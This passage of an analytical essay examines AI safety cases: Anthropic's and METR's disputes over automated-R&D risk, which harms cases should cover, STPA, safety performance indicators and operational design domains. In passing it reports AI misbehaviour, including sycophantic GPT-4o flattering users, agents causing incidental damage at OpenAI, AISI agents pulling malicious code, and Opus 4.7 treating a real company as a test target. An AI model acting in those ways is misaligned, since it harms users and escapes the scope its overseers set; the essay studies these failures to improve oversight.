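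Anthropic has had the same difficulty. In February 2026 it argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Its task-based tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the models could not do this. METR judged in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its August report, Anthropic conceded that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) and that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments.

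CoBench, a newer test, measures how often a model can find the root cause of real problems from Anthropic's past work. Mythos 5 solved 50.3 per cent and Model 2 solved 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Two more gains of 12.5 points would take the score past that level. Progress could slow because the last few problems may be much harder, but a safety case that depends on models scoring below that level may not remain valid for long.

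The next review was based on much more access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution to research. METR and Anthropic therefore disagree about how close the models came to the point where a simple argument from inability stops working.

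A short-lived argument of this kind needs a short T in the general safety claim. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a period of only months. Cotra adds that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. A company-wide assessment also covers models like Model 2, which have no public release to trigger a review.

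### The dispute over which harms to include

Safety engineers object more broadly that frontier safety cases cover too few harms and too little of a system's life. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that these cases often focus on catastrophic risks and on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aerospace system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A developer who tests a finished model and finds no dangerous ability has done only part of that work. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to start with development and continue until the system is retired.

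Ryan Greenblatt, another investigator of the OpenAI incident, makes a different criticism: he argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see the same danger, which safety engineers call "paper safety", but think it comes from using the method badly. In their view, a safety case done properly would itself be a way to collect evidence about risks as the system develops.

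The best argument for including ordinary harms is that they often have the same causes as catastrophes. The CrowdStrike crash started with a routine update, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case note that mundane unreliability could cause severe harm without misalignment. Ordinary failures also happen often enough for a developer to count them. If a company's checks miss one faulty change in 50, the company can discover this within weeks and fix the checks before a much worse change arrives. A company that studies only catastrophes has to judge its safeguards with almost no data on actual failures. Ordinary harms also matter to the people who suffer them. If H contains only catastrophes, it excludes the harm to a user who loses their savings after months of flattery from a chatbot.

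Anthropic justifies its focus by the scale of the potential harm. In its earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave priority to misaligned models acting inside organisations because the potential magnitude is "in range of the very top risks", and because such harm is at least plausible once models can do the work of its research scientists. Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. If one in a thousand of a product's ten million users loses $100, the total loss is $1 million. A catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening has an expected cost of $100 million. Ordinary harms are also easier to correct. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o within days, and courts can award compensation, but there may be no way to recover from losing control of a powerful AI.

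This is a good reason to analyse catastrophes first and in most depth, although it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance in the example were one in a million, the two expected costs would be equal. It is a weaker reason to leave ordinary harms out of a company's safety work altogether, and developers could cover them in a separate safety case. Feakins and colleagues don't want to ignore catastrophes, and their worked example deals with deceptive models and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

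A developer has to state which harms its safety claim covers, because outsiders can't check the claim otherwise. DeepMind has described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a definition, DeepMind has to specify the scale of harm that its safety case covers.

Anthropic's misalignment section also excludes some harms because of their cause, regardless of their size. Mowshowitz points out that it leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, although most of what went wrong at OpenAI looked like incidental damage, including to the company's own training process. Anthropic can reasonably treat mistakes separately, since a model has no reason to hide them and monitors may catch them more easily. But the argument from scale still applies, because a model that disables a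 power grid by accident does as much damage as one that does so deliberately.

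## Methods for managing what lies outside the boundary

No safety case can analyse everything outside the system boundary, but engineers can work out which outside conditions matter, write them down and check them while the system runs. Several methods help with this, though there is little evidence that they find hazards other methods miss.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to find accidents in which nothing breaks. The *STPA Handbook* gives an example from Washington state's car ferries. A local car-rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The devices worked as designed when the ferries carried the cars with their engines off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks removed the disabled cars.

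STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller acts on a process and gets feedback about it. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, the controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. The controller chooses its actions using a "process model", its beliefs about the current state of the process. If the feedback is late or wrong, even a competent controller can do something dangerous.

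The analysis has four steps, shown here for the San Francisco blackout:

1. Define the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is a death because help came late, and the hazard is a robotaxi standing in the way of an emergency vehicle. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint, that robotaxis must not block emergency vehicles.
2. Draw the control structure, including people and organisations. It contains the cars, the remote assistants who advise them, the managers who can suspend the service and the city's dispatchers.
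3. Find the unsafe control actions. Taking an action can be unsafe, but so can failing to take it or taking it at the wrong time.
4. Find out what could cause each unsafe action.

The last two steps might produce a table like this:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stops in a traffic lane to ask for advice | Its rule for asking ignores how busy the assistants are |
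| Remote assistant | Answers too late | Requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them |
| Manager | Suspends the service too late | The manager sees total requests but not blocked streets |
| City dispatcher | Doesn't get a car moved | The dispatcher is on hold |

Although such a table is easy to fill in after the event, an analyst could have written the second row without foreseeing a blackout. In the third step, the analyst considers what happens if an assistant answers too late for any reason, and the answer would be much the same after an earthquake or a failure of the phone network.

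STPA can help identify which assumptions belong in A and which harms belong in H, but it doesn't provide the probability r. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. A regulator who wants to know how often a late answer will block an ambulance needs another method.

### How much more STPA finds

The *STPA Handbook* reports that STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, in all the comparisons it mentions. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, is more cautious about comparing STPA with one older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team asks what would happen if flows, pressures and other conditions deviated from the design. Leveson admits that there are few scientific comparisons of the two methods, and adds that the people applying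 STPA in them have often been inexperienced.

Leveson considers a study by Jamal and colleagues (2022) the best comparison of HAZOP and STPA. It examined a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one unit shut down automatically. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire and had only the information available before the plant opened, then applied STPA. It anticipated the causes of the incident with less than half the people and time.

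The result is impressive, but it comes from one plant, where HAZOP had already missed a hazard. The comparison could show STPA catching something HAZOP had missed, but it was poorly suited to showing the reverse.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied STPA and two older methods to the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The older methods trace accidents to failures of individual parts. STPA produced a larger number of distinct safety requirements but took the students longer. Experience may explain why STPA was slower here and faster at the fertiliser plant. We also can't tell from a count of requirements how many accidents the additional ones would prevent.

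For AI developers, the most relevant trial is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which applied STPA and two related methods to a generic company that uses a coding agent internally. The researchers based this company on published safety frameworks, laws and other public documents. They found four tasks that were not publicly assigned to anyone, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a deployment. One named controller could expand a deployment, but none could shrink it. Testing a model can't reveal such gaps. Because real companies may have filled them without saying so, the researchers present them as things companies should disclose.

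### Listing what the safety case relies on

A narrow safety case can still be honest about its surroundings if it includes the description of the system in context that Barrett and colleagues recommend. Besides sorting everything into three lists, the description should record how the system may change during the period T. For RobotCorp, the fictional robot manufacturer, the lists look like this:

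| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Assured | The configured agent with its software and permissions; the monitoring of its code; changes that make the robots more resilient |
| Relied on without assurance | The Gemini model as Google supplies it; the internet; the company's corporate functions; laws and regulators; the person who makes the decision |
| Out of scope | Errors in code written by people |

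The last entry belongs in this category because an earlier RobotCorp safety case already covers human-written code, although Barrett and colleagues do not label the entry that way.

The middle row is the most useful because it lists the assumptions that somebody needs to watch. If AISI had filled it in before its tests in July 2026, it would have had to write that its agents would use the internet only to fetch what they needed, and perhaps also that strangers on GitHub would recognise malicious code. A reviewer who read either assumption would probably have asked AISI for evidence.

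The lists also show when one company's safety case is no use to another. RobotCorp's team had hoped to build on DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme harmfully, but that argument relied on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp would not get with the model. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind's case had assumed a threshold of $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply their models with "safety application conditions", as makers of railway components do. These state the assumptions under which a component is safe and what the buyer must do to meet them.

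It's less clear whether writing such a description uncovers new hazards. Barrett and colleagues found some, but mainly by comparing a draft of the case with British government guidance on disloyal employees. They realised from this that they had not considered whether the agent could manipulate staff, teach a malicious employee new skills or help an outsider get access to data. Four people carried out the trial over 12 weeks for an imaginary company, and no second team looked for the same hazards by another method. Many objections to the case remained open. One was that using the agent for a long time may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, and the team did not think more evidence could settle this.

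### Safety performance indicators

An assumption that is true at deployment can later become false. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Everyone believed that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor. Scientists had originally proved this with tests, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. During a restart, the two reacted and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, even though they worked as designed.

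Leveson recommends creating an indicator for each assumption behind a hazard analysis, so that somebody notices when one stops being true. At Shell's Moerdijk plant, an indicator could have flagged any change in the catalyst. Chemical companies commonly count leaks instead, but Leveson writes that leak counts would not have revealed the rising risk before the major accidents of recent decades. This argument benefits from hindsight. Similar incidents had also occurred at other Shell plants after the catalyst changed, but these warnings did not lead to the right action.

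UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires such monitoring. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), developers must use safety performance indicators to systematically collect possible violations of their safety claims. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. A measurement of how smoothly a car takes corners therefore counts as a safety performance indicator only if the developer can show that smoothness affects a safety claim.

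Counting the harm itself is often too slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet causes at most one serious injury per million hours, a company needs about three million hours without such an injury. It therefore has to measure something that changes earlier, such as how long cars wait for advice.

The choice of measurement matters a great deal. In the invented queue from the blackout example, the staff answered 10 requests per minute on an ordinary evening and 20 after the lights failed. A manager who watched only the number of answers would have seen the team's output double. Suppose the safety case assumes that every car gets an answer within two minutes. With 20 answers per minute, this holds until 40 cars are waiting, so the company can set its threshold there. Solving

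400 × (1 − e^(−t/20)) = 40

gives t ≈ 2.1, so the alert would go off about two minutes after the failure. If the company measured only the waits of cars that had already received an answer, it would learn of the problem about two minutes later, when 74 cars were waiting.

An alert also needs a planned response and someone with the authority to carry it out. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about their agents' message board and let the evaluation continue.

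Evidence that safety performance indicators prevent accidents is hard to find. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* notes that, as far as its authors knew in 2024, nobody had even published a standard way to build them into a safety case.

### Checking the operational design domain at runtime

A car can also check whether it is still within its operational design domain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, develop such a check for a driverless parking system. They list the tasks the car must perform, such as detecting obstacles, and the surroundings that affect each task. They then trace possible accidents back to measurable conditions and set limits for each condition. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres per hour, and the thickest class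 of fog has visibility below 60 metres.

While the car drives, its sensors measure these conditions. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, combines the measurements with uncertainty about the neural network and its training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the obstacle detector finds 99.9 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 97 per cent in thick fog, and that the sensors put the chance of thick fog at 40 per cent. The probability of detecting a pedestrian is then

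0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.97 ≈ 98.7 per cent.

The car would miss about 13 times as many pedestrians as in clear air, so it should slow down or stop.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also adjust the limits automatically, using simulated drives, and some of the results are odd. When the sun is low, one rule puts the car inside its domain if the vehicle lighting is dim and outside it if the lighting is bright. Another rule excludes speeds above about 44 kilometres per hour, while a third allows speeds above 57 unless it is raining hard. The lighting rule may reflect a real weakness of the detector, such as sensitivity to glare, or just a quirk of the simulations. The speed rules conflict as printed, so an engineer would have to resolve the conflict before a car could rely on them.

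Runtime checks cover only conditions that someone has listed and that a sensor can measure. On the evening of the San Francisco blackout, a check that covered rain, fog and light but not the queue for remote assistance would have found nothing wrong.

### Operational design domains for general AI

A chatbot's operating conditions can't be defined by roads or weather, and its users can ask it about anything. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this makes a general assessment of a chatbot's safety intractable. Aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general, and Khlaaf wants assessors to likewise carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use of an AI system.

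Khlaaf describes the domain of an AI system using five categories:

- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including those who label training data
- the "vector", the part of the system through which a harm arises
- characteristics protected by law, such as race or age
- the assets at stake

Assessors choose an application, go through the other categories and look for hazards that arise when the categories combine. They rate each hazard by severity and probability, propose ways to reduce it and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk remains. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin is more likely to miss the disease in patients who are not white.

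For the GPT-4o update, an entry might list personal advice as the application, the end user as the person affected and users' ratings in the training data as the vector. The hazard would be that the model endorses a reckless plan. But none of the five categories covers how long a person uses the system, and much of the possible harm from flattery builds up over months. Khlaaf encourages assessors to add categories, so they could add duration of use, but only if they had already thought of it. Khlaaf presents the method in a position paper and doesn't test whether assessors who use it find more hazards.

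Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and pedestrians, whereas a neural network works with arrays of numbers and may group situations quite differently. In one of their examples, an image-recognition model mistook street art on a building for a bus. A network may cope easily with fog that is hard for a human driver, yet have trouble with a painted wall on a sunny day that a human would find easy. Testing more kinds of weather could then give engineers false confidence.

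Ryan and McDermid therefore want engineers to investigate how the trained model divides the world into categories, and to build monitors for the gaps they find. They are unsure how feasible this is, and each retraining could move the gaps. Their argument concerns image recognition, but Anthropic's cyber evaluations suggest that language models have a similar problem. Anthropic distinguished between fictional targets and real companies, but Opus 4.7 recognised that one company was real and still counted it as part of the exercise. The evaluators would have understood a written domain of "fictional targets only", yet it would not have shown them how the model would apply it.

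### The case against ever wider boundaries

All these methods add to what engineers have to consider, and the work can quickly become unmanageable. Khlaaf's categories list 8 kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of assets, which combine in 1,064 ways for a single application, before the assessor considers vectors. Assessing each combination for ten minutes would take more than four working weeks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* keeps its diagrams simple because a full one would be too dense to use. It also leaves out losses to society as a whole, because including them would blur the boundary and make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". Even so, it predicts that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

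Nobody can monitor an assumption that nobody has written down. Ariane 5's engineers could not compare the rocket's trajectory with a limit that appeared in no specification. This is a convincing reason to list assumptions, but a weaker reason to widen the boundary. RobotCorp can write down that it relies on a particular version of Gemini, and check that the version hasn't changed, without analysing how Google trains it. Listing assumptions takes far less work than fully analysing them.

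A long list of assumptions also produces more false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 200 assumptions and each monitor has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day. The staff will get two false alarms a day on average, and may stop taking alarms seriously. The company therefore has to choose the assumptions whose failure would do the most damage, and it may misjudge which those are. The list also can't include what nobody has imagined, like the radio signals that Layzell's evolved circuits picked up.

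Including the developer, the customer, the regulator and the public in the system could weaken responsibility, because each can expect another to act. Leveson's version of the control structure addresses this by giving each controller a responsibility, the authority to act on it and a way to be held accountable. A wider diagram drawn this way can make responsibility clearer, because it shows which tasks have no owner. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found its four unassigned tasks this way. But putting someone in a diagram doesn't oblige them to do anything. The GitHub maintainer who refused the malicious code, for example, had never agreed to protect anyone from AISI's agents.

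A supplier can use safety application conditions to pass on a duty that the buyer cannot fulfil. For example, a model's developer could require customers to check every line of code the model writes, knowing that they bought it because it writes faster than they can read. British gas engineers were in a similar position before hatches let them inspect flues hidden above ceilings.
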